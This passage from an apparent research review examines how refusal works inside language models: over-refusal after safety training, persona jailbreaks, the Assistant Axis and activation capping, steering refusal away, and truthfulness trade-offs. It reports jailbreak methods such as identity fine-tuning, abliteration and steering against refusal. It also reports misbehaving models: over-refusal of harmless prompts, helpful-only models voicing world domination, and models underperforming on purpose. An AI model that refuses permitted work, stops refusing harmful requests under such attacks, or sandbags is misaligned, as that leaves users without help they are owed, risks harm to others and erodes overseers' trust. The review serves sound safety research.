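If safety data teach a model to treat fictional framing as a sign of harm, the model should start refusing harmless requests in the same framing. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, found exactly this. They trained Llama-3-8B on disguised harmful requests, mostly long prompts in the style of role-play, that had sometimes fooled it. The training replies were safe answers that the model itself had given. They then measured over-refusal on two sets of harmless prompts with similar role-play, persona or hypothetical framing:

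| Training | Harmful compliance, disguised requests | Refusal, harmless role-play-style prompts (two sets) | Refusal, ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4%, 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts (control) | 12.8% | 32.4%, 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Disguised harmful prompts | 2.1% | 83.8%, 80.4% | 32.0% |
| The same, plus harmless role-play-style prompts | 5.1% | 49.0%, 51.2% | 14.3% |

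Control training on the same number of examples raised over-refusal by only 8 to 10 points, compared with about 60 for the safety training, so the disguised prompts caused most of the increase. The control also raised the model's compliance with plainly harmful requests from 1.1% to 6.8%, even though the model had trained only on its own answers to ordinary questions.

The last row comes close to the test that the work on directions lacked. The harmful half of the training data was identical, and the only addition was an equal number of harmless prompts with similar framing and helpful replies. This removed about half of the increase in over-refusal, so much of the association between role-play and refusal came from the data. Over-refusal remained well above its original level, especially in a 3-billion-parameter Llama, where it fell from over 90% to between 52% and 72%. Gupta and colleagues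 suggest that smaller models have less capacity to tell a request's framing from its purpose.

Changing activations directly can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) restored some refusals by reversing the average activation shift that a role-play scenario causes, but this raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 87.4 in Gemma-2-9B (*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*).

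None of these experiments tested ordinary fiction, such as a short story with a poisoner in it. The harmless prompts were designed to resemble attacks, so the models would probably refuse a novelist less often than they refused these prompts. The closest evidence on creative writing is still the earlier experiment in which Llama was trained on harmless poems.

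## The model's identity and default persona

A model that plays a pirate on request normally remains an AI assistant playing a pirate, and it can still name its developer if asked. The assistant is also a persona, but training has made it the default for every conversation, and refusing harmful requests is part of its character. If refusal depends on this default persona, changing the default should weaken refusal more than adding a role on top of it.

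### Training a new identity

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tried to replace the default persona by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on a few harmless conversations that gave the model a new name and an obedient character. Afterwards, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to up to 87.3% of the test requests, and Llama to up to 72.1%. Before the training, neither model gave any fully harmful answers, even when a system prompt assigned it the same obedient identity.

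But besides giving the models a new name, the training taught them to open their answers with a fixed promise of obedience, and the researchers worded the test requests the same way as the training requests. The models may have learned only to begin with the promise, which would make a refusal unlikely. The earlier results on lists and poems make this plausible, since protecting the first few words of a reply prevented nearly all of the damage there. Mixing a few safety examples into the training data also cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 87.3% to 13.0%, which fits a shallow habit better than a deep change of character. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one model on only the new name and another on only the promise.

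In Li and colleagues' study of medical and Singapore questions, GPT-4 wrote the Singapore answers, and about 15% of them mentioned being an AI or a language model. Removing these mentions from the reformatted answers raised Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe replies from 3.1% to 39.3%, the jump reported earlier. The rate rose less in Mistral-7B and hardly at all in Qwen2-7B. They conclude that such reminders preserve the assistant identity and matter more than the format of the answers or a role description.

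However, the reminders usually came with an apology or an "I can't", because GPT-4 lacked recent information about the city. The researchers searched for those phrases too, so the edited data contained fewer examples of declining anything, as well as fewer reminders that the model was an AI. Training on data that keeps "as an AI" but omits "I can't" would show which of the two protected refusal.

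### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They began with 275 roles, ranging from consultants and tutors to ghosts and hive minds. Each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions for each role, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model checked which answers were in character, and the average activation over those answers became the role's vector. The models also answered the same questions as themselves. The axis is the difference:

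axis = mean(default assistant) − mean(role vectors)

Subtracting two averages always produces some direction, so Lu and colleagues checked whether the axis matched a major source of variation among the characters. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end, but was not near the extremes of the other main components. The first component also had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the axis at each model's middle layer. The characters therefore seem to differ inside the models mainly in how much they resemble the assistant, at least for this list of roles.

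Some of this structure predates assistant training. When Lu and colleagues steered base models toward the assistant end and had them complete sentences about their work, the models more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. The assistant persona apparently builds on helpful human characters the model learns about in pretraining.

To find out what moves a model along the axis, the researchers had other AI models play users in long conversations. Help with coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. A model's position depended mostly on the latest user message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Technical questions and requests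 for edits or checklists kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience moved it away, as did requests to write in a particular author's voice, which are an ordinary part of creative writing.

Distance from the assistant persona correlates moderately with harmful compliance. Lu and colleagues had the models play each of the 275 roles, asked an unrelated question, and then asked a harmful one. The position of the first reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the second question. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Farther away, the rate of harmful answers also depended on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Similarly, in the role-play training experiments, training on villains reduced refusal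 far more than training on benign characters.

The researchers also steered models along the axis during attacks that assigned them harmful personas. Without steering, these attacks produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the questions came without a persona. Steering toward the assistant made harmful replies much less common, but refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models. The models mostly answered a harmless version of the question. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of vandalism. The assistant persona therefore makes replies less harmful mainly by redirecting them, so counting refusals would miss most of the effect.

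Steering away from the assistant raised the rate of harmful replies only slightly, perhaps because the rate was already so high. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a similar asymmetry in GPT-4o. Training on bad advice in one narrow area can make a model malicious in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI split the model's activations into about two million features and looked for those that weakened during such training. The one that weakened most is normally strongest at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Restoring it in the misaligned model brought misaligned answers below 1% without making the model incoherent. Features of this kind seem to protect against misalignment, but suppressing them in the original model often did little to cause it. The experiment measured malicious answers to open-ended questions, so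 it doesn't show whether these features affect refusal.

### Limiting movement along the axis

Steering pushes every activation by the same amount, even when the model is already behaving as the assistant. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the reading along the axis falls below a threshold τ. For an axis v of length 1, the new activation is

h' = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

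Suppose τ is 5. If the reading h·v is 7, the minimum is 0 and h doesn't change. If the reading is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v to h, which raises the reading to 5. The part of h perpendicular to the axis doesn't change.

The researchers set τ close to the assistant's average reading and applied the cap to a block of middle-to-late layers in Qwen and Llama. Harmful replies to the persona attacks fell by nearly 60%. Performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not decline, and a few scores rose slightly, so holding a model near its default persona evidently need not weaken these abilities. The true reduction in harmful replies may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on the same kinds of tests.

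The four ability tests also leave out fiction writing, the skill most likely to decline. If writing in another voice moves a model away from the assistant persona, preventing that movement could make its fiction worse. The tests don't measure over-refusal either.

In one conversation, an attack cast Qwen as a broker who helps with insider trading. With the cap, Qwen still took the role, but it suggested lawful alternatives or refused. Without the cap, it gave unethical advice at first. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, and Qwen's activations drifted back into the assistant's range. When the user next asked a harmful question, about a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs. This suggests that ordinary helpful work can restore refusal, though the change of subject may also explain the result.

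### Steering toward a compliant persona

Zhong and Li studied a narrower trait than resemblance to the assistant, and found a much larger effect on refusal. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B one set of instructions to answer every question in full and another to withhold information. Subtracting the average activations gave a direction for a compliant persona. They added this direction at layer 20 and tried to bring refusal back in two ways, by removing the persona direction again and by adding the refusal direction. The table shows refusal rates on the 313 harmful requests:

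| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona steering at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Steering, persona removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Steering, persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Steering, persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Steering, persona removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Steering, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |
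| Steering, refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Steering, refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Steering, refusal added at layer 14 and persona removed at layer 22 | 31.9% | 69.3% |

According to Zhong and Li, the 56.2% of Llama's steered replies categorized as "degenerate" were typically incoherent or off-topic. Llama may therefore have stopped refusing some harmful requests because it could no longer respond to them coherently, even though it still handled everyday questions.

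The 96.8% at layer 20 looks like the most impressive result, but it follows almost directly from the arithmetic. For a persona direction p of length 1, steering changes the activation to h + αp. Removing p at the same layer then gives

(h + αp) − ((h + αp)·p)p = h − (h·p)p

The added part disappears whatever the value of α, leaving the original activation without its own persona component. The result shows that Llama can refuse normally without that component, so a model doesn't need an uncompliant persona reading at layer 20 to refuse, although a strongly compliant reading can stop it from refusing.

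The failure at layer 18 is also unsurprising because a removal there comes before the steering it is meant to undo. At layer 22, two layers after the steering, removing the persona direction still restored most of Llama's refusals, so most of the effect was still carried along that direction. At layer 24, the same removal restored only about half, which suggests that the intervening layers had already turned much of the persona signal into something else. The random control supports this reading, although Zhong and Li ran it only at layer 22.

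### Dependence without a shared direction

The cosine similarity between the persona and refusal directions is small in both models, −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Steering along one direction can still suppress the behavior associated with the other, because later layers can combine information from several directions.

Suppose that refusal is the direction r = (1, 0), the compliant persona is p = (0, 1), and a harmful request gives the activation h = (3, 0). A later layer makes the model refuse whenever

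(h·r) − 2(h·p)

is positive. At first the result is 3 and the model refuses. Adding 2p changes the activation to (3, 2) and the result to 3 − 4 = −1, so the model answers. The refusal reading is 3 in both cases, and the two directions are at an exact right angle.

Zhong and Li propose that the persona reading acts as a gate, determining whether the refusal signal gets through at all, instead of subtracting from it. A strong enough refusal signal could overcome a subtraction but not a closed gate. As evidence for a gate in the late layers, they point out that adding the refusal direction at layer 14 did not restore Llama's refusals, while adding it at layer 22 partly did.

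The last row of the table weakens this argument. Removing the persona at layer 22 restored refusal to 85.9% in Llama, but only to 31.9% when the researchers had also added the refusal direction at layer 14. The early addition was suppressing refusals, so its failure to restore them is weak evidence about a gate. Zhong and Li acknowledge that the early addition may cause a separate kind of failure. The late addition is better evidence because it restored many refusals of harmful requests without causing any on the everyday questions, so it did not force the model to refuse everything. The late layers are also where refusal seemed to fail after instruction training.

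Zhong and Li also argue that the small cosines rule out direct cancellation, in which the persona vector subtracts from the refusal reading. This doesn't quite follow, because the change in the reading depends on the length of the step as well as the cosine. With a cosine of −0.18, a step of length 20 lowers the refusal reading by 3.6, which would more than cancel a reading of 3. Removing the part of the persona vector that overlaps with the refusal direction before steering would show how much cancellation contributes.

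The choice of persona is a more basic problem. The compliant direction was computed from two sets of instructions, one telling the model to withhold answers, in some cases by refusing outright, and the other telling it not to. "Compliant" is therefore nearly the opposite of "refusing" by definition, so steering toward it should be expected to affect refusal. Zhong and Li also computed directions for eight other traits, including patience and arrogance, but tested only their effects on tone and coherence. If steering toward patience also weakened refusal, that would be better evidence that refusal is linked to personas in general. The experiment also needs a control that steers with a random vector of the same length, since the existing random control only removed a direction.

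The compliant persona does not seem to depart from the default assistant. Zhong and Li computed an assistant axis for their own models. At layer 20, the compliant persona's cosine with this axis was +0.10 in Llama and +0.13 in Qwen, while the refusal direction's was −0.12 and −0.06. These small values fit the finding by Lu and colleagues that steering toward the assistant mainly redirects answers, although their models were much larger.

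### The model's picture of its user

A model's refusals can also depend on what kind of person it seems to be talking to. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested this in Llama 2 13B chat in *Who's asking?*. They built directions for user traits such as altruism, selfishness and curiosity by contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to questions about each trait. The test used 100 harmful requests, rewritten to be less blatant because the model had refused all of the originals. About a tenth of the rewrites were no longer harmful.

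Without steering, the model answered 39% of them. Steering it away from its representation of a selfish user raised this to 52%, the largest increase of any trait. When statements were added to the prompt instead, most antisocial ones made the model answer less, and among the positive traits only curiosity clearly made it answer more. These statements also tended to increase refusals of harmless requests, whereas steering mainly affected the harmful ones.

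Steering directly against refusal raised the compliance rate by only 7.7% in relative terms, to about 42%. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that changing the user persona works better than steering refusal directly. But they built their refusal vector from statements about declining to respond, not from the model's reactions to harmful requests. That same year, Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals with a direction based on such reactions. The comparison may therefore show only that Ghandeharioun's refusal vector was weak. The scores also count any reply that starts to answer or shows willingness, even if it contains nothing harmful.

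To see why the user persona mattered, the researchers copied steered activations into a second prompt that asked the model to describe the request or the user's motives. Subtracting the selfish trait made the descriptions more charitable. For instance, the model described a request for misinformation about a current event as an interest in writing a "fictional study" to encourage critical thinking. In this case, refusal seems to weaken because the request looks more innocent, rather than because a late layer blocks a refusal the model has already prepared.

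The directions for selfish, power-seeking and unlawful users had cosines of 0.88, 0.76 and 0.74 with the refusal vector. These are far higher than Zhong and Li's values, but the two sets are hard to compare. The vectors behind the higher values all came from the same kind of yes/no question, and vectors trained toward "yes" resembled one another whatever their subject. Their average cosine with refusal was 0.59. Selfishness stands out from that average, but its 0.88 is much less striking than it would be by itself.

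*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment with a better control. Shifting a model's representation of the user's intent from adversarial to benign cut refusal of the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Changing unrelated attributes of the user did not have this effect, so a general disturbance of the activations can't explain the drop. As the steering increased, refusal leveled off instead of disappearing, which suggests that the request itself still had a large effect.

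This dependence on the user can be reasonable, because the right answer to a question may depend on what someone plans to do with it, and a model that ignored intent would refuse more harmless requests. It is harder to defend when refusals depend on traits unrelated to harm. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), adding a user's biography made most models refuse more harmful tasks, and mentioning a mental health condition tended to increase refusals further. Under attack, the effect varied between models, and DeepSeek 3.2 refused nothing with or without the personal details. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that adding a sociodemographic persona to prompts changed how often models refused harmless requests. Black, white and transgender personas, for example, drew more refusals, though the choice of model mattered more than the persona.

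### What helpful-only training does to character

If refusal is part of the assistant's character, training it away might change other parts of that character. Some developers make helpful-only models, which comply with every request, to measure dangerous capabilities that an ordinary model would refuse to show. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7% before any further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on some harmless datasets raised that score up to threefold.

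The 2026 study *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examined five helpful-only models, including versions of Claude and Qwen. Some were misaligned on questions unrelated to harmful requests. One Qwen-based model suggested crimes to users and said it wanted world domination. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 was misaligned much less often, and usually when it was, it said it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Most of the models supported users' delusions, and most still helped with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse. Many were also less warm. When a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else, they often answered the question without acknowledging the loss.

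The developers of these models had not published their training methods, so the researchers trained three models of their own to comply with harmful requests. These models showed many of the same problems. As a control, the researchers replaced the harmful data with the same amount of harmless data. Compliance with harmful requests stayed low, and no severe misalignment appeared. This control, which many studies of refusal lack, shows that ordinary fine-tuning did not cause the change in character.

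The study doesn't show, however, that losing refusal caused the misalignment. The training also gave the models practice in writing harmful answers, which could affect their character directly, and different sources of such answers led to different amounts of misalignment. A Qwen model whose makers had suppressed refusal by "abliteration", which edits the refusal direction out of the weights, was somewhat misaligned too. But another researcher reported in a comment on the study that this method mostly left a model's other tendencies intact.

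Several of the models had mostly stopped refusing harmful requests but still described themselves much as the original assistant would. When the user asked about a harmful request they had complied with, they often expressed regret and disavowed their answer as inappropriate. This fits the suspicion that training like Qi's may change a model's habit of refusing more than its identity.

The researchers then tried to change the character as well, by writing a description of a coherent helpful-only persona and training models on questions about it, in some cases with added synthetic documents. The resulting models still complied with harmful requests, but they were less misaligned, expressed regret less often, and followed instructions to refuse more reliably. Much of the damage to the earlier models' character therefore came from how they had lost refusal, and was not inevitable. The new models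 still tended to support delusions, and those trained on synthetic documents more often underperformed on purpose when a good result would have hindered a goal they had been given. Even the most consistent of them often described themselves as ordinary harmless assistants when asked how they had been trained.

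## Admitting ignorance and avoiding false statements

A good assistant also declines some harmless requests because it doesn't know the answer, lacks a necessary ability, or needs the user to clarify the question. These replies often sound like refusals of harmful requests, including the "I'm sorry". If a model uses the same internal mechanisms to produce both, teaching it to admit ignorance or make fewer false statements could change how it handles harmful requests.

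### Four versions of one request

Public test sets for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals differ in subject and wording, which makes the two kinds of refusal hard to compare. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore built 213 sets of four closely matched requests for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In one set, all four requests ask for a phone number. A model should decline to give a fictional character's number because it doesn't exist, and should decline to give a neighbor's because it is private. It can help with the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

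Researchers studied Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, both as released and after further training. Because developers rarely disclose how they trained a model to refuse, the researchers trained each model in the same two steps, first to decline questions beyond its knowledge and then to refuse harmful requests. Llama refused 15.2% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones when trained in this order, and 74.8% when trained in the reverse order.

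They also trained copies on only one lesson. Each lesson increased both kinds of refusal:

| Model | Trivia questions declined: before | Knowledge lesson | Safety lesson | Harmful requests refused: before | Knowledge lesson | Safety lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.2% | 39.7% | 32.3% | 21.4% | 31.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen | 24.5% | 45.2% | 40.0% | 12.3% | 24.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemma | 12.2% | 37.5% | 41.9% | 57.1% | 70.0% | 70.2% |

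After the safety training, Llama's correct trivia answers fell from 63.1% to 48.5%, while its wrong answers barely changed (19.8% to 19.2%). It seems to have become more reluctant to answer in general rather than better at noticing what it didn't know. The experiment had no control with unrelated training. Llama's refusal rates on harmful requests before the training are also puzzling, because the study of 95 role-play characters measured 98.5% refusal for the same model on the same public set.

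### The shared direction

For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from the refused requests and their answerable counterparts. The knowledge and safety directions were most similar between a quarter and halfway through the network, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models. Two newer models gave values close to these.

The researchers then split each direction into a shared part, which lies midway between the two, and a remainder. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, which they take as a sign that it dominates. But these lengths follow from the cosine c alone:

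shared part = √((1 + c)/2), remainder = √((1 − c)/2)

When the cosine c is 0.75, the shared part is 0.94 and the separate part is 0.35. Even two directions at right angles would have a shared part of 0.71, so the split adds no evidence beyond the cosine.

A high cosine similarity may mean only that both processes end in the same kind of reply. The researchers kept only sets in which every model declined both requests it should decline, and they read the activations just before the reply. Zhao's group found that activations at that point cluster by whether the model is about to refuse. The shared direction could therefore represent the upcoming refusal, regardless of the reason for it. In the last layer, this direction favors words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separates words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about availability. Son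 and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

The answerable requests could also contribute to the overlap. The instructions for writing both kinds of answerable request favored public institutions and official contacts, so the shared direction may partly reflect the difference between an obscure person and a well-known office.

Adding either direction made the models refuse more answerable requests, strongly in Llama and weakly in Gemma, so both directions can cause refusal. To show that both kinds of refusal depend on the shared part, the researchers would have had to remove that part and count the refusals that remained.

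### Why safety refusal generalizes further

Son and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations. A probe trained to separate refused from answerable safety requests was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge requests. A probe trained on the knowledge requests was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety requests, where guessing gives 50%. The gap persisted in the newer models, with the lessons reversed, and on a second set of requests. The researchers infer that safety refusal relies more on the shared component.

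Another explanation is that a knowledge probe can succeed by detecting invented names, which the safety requests don't contain. This would also explain why knowledge probes were about 95% accurate on knowledge requests, while safety probes were only 82% to 86% accurate on safety requests.

The training results agree with the probe results. The safety lesson raised the rate of declined trivia questions by 15 to 30 percentage points, while the knowledge lesson raised the rate of refused harmful requests by 10 to 13. But the lessons used different data and the tests had different starting rates, so this is only weak support.

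### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared more kinds of refusal and found less overlap. Their 11 categories include hate speech, crime, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, unsupported tasks and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, the direction for general safety refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the one for crime, 0.30 with the one for unsupported tasks and 0.13 with the one for incomplete questions. Directions from different samples of the same category typically had cosine similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise can't explain the differences.

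Yet steering along any of the 11 directions eventually made the model refuse almost everything. The table groups seven directions related to safety and four related to missing information or abilities, and gives the range within each group:

| Steering strength | Safety directions: harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Other directions: harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
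|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93–97% | 21–29% | 89–95% | 20–24% |
| 30 | 95–99% | 56–82% | 91–96% | 38–40% |
| 60 | 99–100% | 96–100% | 94–100% | 47–71% |
| 100 | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob, with nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal for every direction. That is true at the weakest and strongest settings, but in between, the safety directions cause far more over-refusal. The absolute levels are also odd, because the unmodified model refuses half of these harmless requests by design, and a gentle push toward refusal lowers that share to a quarter when it should not.

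Distinct directions can have similar effects if each partly overlaps with a common refusal direction. At strength 30, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 adds 24 to the refusal reading (30 × 0.8), and one with a cosine of 0.4 adds the same amount at strength 60. The table roughly fits this pattern, since the other directions caused about as much over-refusal at strength 60 as the safety directions did at 30.

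The rest of each direction seems to affect the reason the model gives for refusing. Gemma's refusals all cited its own limits when it was steered along the direction for requests that treat it as human, and all cited safety or ethics when it was steered along the direction for inappropriate topics. Llama was less consistent, and about half of its replies cited safety even when it was steered along the "human" direction.

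Both studies can be right about a shared component even though their cosines differ. Son's group matched its requests by topic and format, while the other study's 11 categories differ in both. The studies also used different layers.

Removing a direction is better evidence of dependence than adding one. When Joad and colleagues removed one safety direction from Gemma, the model refused at most 15% of the harmful requests in any category, although it had refused all of them before. It also stopped refusing more than half of the incomplete, ambiguous, unsupported and "human" requests, but still refused 34% to 45% of them. This suggests that these other refusals depend partly on the safety direction, but the experiment did not include removing a random direction for comparison.

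In another test, removing the 11 category directions one at a time eliminated at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, and usually under 4%. A direction can therefore induce refusal without being necessary for it, so similar steering results are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. In the paper's detailed results, removing a direction built from all the categories eliminated an average of only 35% to 46% of refusals in three models. The paper's summary gives 70% to 87% for this direction, but those figures belong to directions built in other ways.

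### Sparse autoencoders

To look for the shared component, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction and each z is that feature's strength, which is usually zero. For Gemma, 16,384 features represent an activation of 3,584 numbers. With so many features, each can specialize, and people can often recognize what activates it, such as requests to transcribe audio. The features can therefore separate signals that overlap in the original activation.

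For each category, the researchers ranked features by how much more often they were active for refused requests than for answered ones. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. The researchers call these features a shared core and say that more specialized features determine the style of refusal.

The count may exaggerate the overlap. Few features are active on any one token, so many of the 1,000 could have been inactive for both groups and tied at zero. Sorting those ties in the same order would put the same features on every list. The steering results are better evidence, since steering with the top ten features for each category increased refusal much more than steering with random features did.

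### Recognizing a bad question

A model can recognize that a question has no answer and still answer it. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested 11 models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on impossible mathematics and code questions, such as the cotangent of −540°. Along a single direction in the models' activations, a randomly chosen impossible question scored higher than a randomly chosen answerable one about 94% of the time. But this direction had an average cosine of only 0.087 with the safety refusal direction. In five of six comparisons, the angle between the two directions was similar in the base model, so most of the separation between them predates instruction training.

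The low figure depends partly on the method, which first removed the main ways answerable questions vary. Without this step, the average cosine was 0.24. Still, in the strongest cases, steering along the recognition direction changed how often models pointed out the problem by 33 to 52 points more than random steering did. The models almost never used ordinary refusal language for these questions, so Du and Hu could not compare two kinds of outright refusal. Their result concerns whether a model recognizes a reason to decline, while Son's group used matched requests to capture cases where the model does decline.

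Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found that the direction for one kind of refusal can affect another kind even when the two directions barely overlap. In Qwen3-4B, the directions for ambiguous, unknowable and harmful requests had cosines of 0.09 to 0.19. The model at first said that it didn't recall a fictional film character, but it invented an actress for the role when the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests. Subtracting random vectors had no such effect. The directions for unknowable and harmful requests each affected refusals of the other kind, while the direction for ambiguous requests affected refusals of unknowable requests but not harmful ones.

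The cosine between the knowledge and harm directions was 0.19, far below the 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues measured. How the harmless requests were written may explain much of the difference. Itai and colleagues replaced the whole harmful task, for example changing lock-picking to meal planning, while Son and colleagues usually changed only the target.

### Truthfulness at the expense of refusal

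Training a model to decline more can increase both kinds of refusal, but making it more truthful can weaken safety refusal. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested two existing methods that adjust a model's activations to reduce false statements. Both made Llama-3-8B more compliant with harmful requests. With one of them, Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters gave unsafe replies to 26.0%, 8.9% and 20.6% of the AdvBench requests. The paper doesn't report rates for these models without the method, though He's group had found no fully harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter model on 520 requests.

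Mahmoud and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to give false answers, then steered the model against the resulting direction. At the strongest setting, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, while harmful compliance on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. A weaker setting raised accuracy only to 15.6% and harmful compliance to 2.2%. The experiment did not include a random vector of equal length as a control. Some of the published replies also begin with garbled phrases such as "I'm't excited", which suggests that the steering disturbed the model in other ways.

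Weakening refusal does not itself make a model more truthful. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, TruthfulQA scores fell slightly. If there is a trade-off between refusal and truthfulness, it may run mainly one way.

To explain it, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for attention heads involved in both behaviors. They disabled each head and measured how much less likely a false answer and a true answer became:

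influence = drop in log-probability of false answer − drop in log-probability of true answer

A positive value means that the head favors the false answer. When the same measurement was applied to refusals and harmful answers, many of the heads that favored false answers also favored refusals. Changing the activations of the top 20 shared heads increased harmful compliance, which shows that these heads matter for refusal.

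The overlap does not show that the heads carry a signal specific to false statements. Both tests asked the model to choose between answers labeled A and B, so heads that handle answer letters could appear in both. The refusal test also used only requests that the model had stopped refusing under truthfulness steering, which makes overlap more likely. The researchers did not report how much overlap to expect by chance or give a comparison with 20 random heads.

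### Separating the two signals

Mahmoud and colleagues next tried to protect refusal during fine-tuning on harmless commonsense questions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the attention heads and looked for features that contributed to refusals or to wrong answers. After discarding features that contributed to both, they used the remaining refusal features to define a protected subspace S. At each training step, they removed the part of the gradient g that lay in this subspace:

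g' = g − projection of g onto S

The model could still learn, but not by changing those features directly. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

| Training | Accuracy on the trained task | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 67.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.2% | 68.7% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
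| LoRA | 80.8% | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| LoRA, refusal features protected | 82.7% | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| LoRA, random features protected | 81.9% | not given | 3.1% | 0.6% |

The paper reports an average of 56.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and a gain of about 19 points, but the seven scores average 68.7%, so the gain is about 6 points. LoRA is the fairer comparison because the new method also uses it. Compared with LoRA, protection raised accuracy on the trained task by 2 points and lowered the seven-task average by 1.3 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average fell by 2.1 points, while harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 3.2% to 1.6%.

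LoRA had done little damage to refusal, so these improvements amount to only a few requests. The effect was clearer in a harder test, where a tenth of the training examples were harmful, and it depended on which features were protected. Harmful compliance on AdvBench was 55.2% after LoRA training, 40.0% with random features protected and 4.0% with refusal features protected.

Protecting refusal did not make the models less truthful. On TruthfulQA's single-answer test, Llama scored 34.8% before training, 33.2% after LoRA training and 36.5% with protection. Qwen scored 47.3%, 43.8% and 49.3%. Refusal and truthfulness can apparently improve together, at least when a model learns to answer commonsense questions. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not add this protection to the truthfulness methods that had weakened refusal, so we don't know whether those methods could keep their gains without the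 same loss of safety.

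## Mathematics and step-by-step reasoning

Fine-tuning on commonsense questions reduced Llama's refusal only slightly, at least with LoRA. Training on mathematics and code can reduce it much more, especially when the examples contain long written reasoning. A reasoning model is a chat model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers usually train this skill on mathematics, science and programming problems, which contain nothing harmful to imitate.

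### Excuses in the written reasoning

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Three are s1.1 models, which are Qwen2.5 chat models further trained on only 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle problems with written reasoning. The others include two models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model, small reasoning models from Microsoft and Nvidia, and UniReason, which was trained on 47,000 mathematics problems.

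Yong and Bach sent each model the 313 StrongREJECT requests without any attack. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of them, and the reasoning models to between 60% and 95%. A reply counted as harmful if it contained a single non-trivial detail, which is a low bar, but it was the same before and after training. They fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens, compared with up to 8,000 in their tests of ability, so some models may have had to answer before they finished reasoning about the request.

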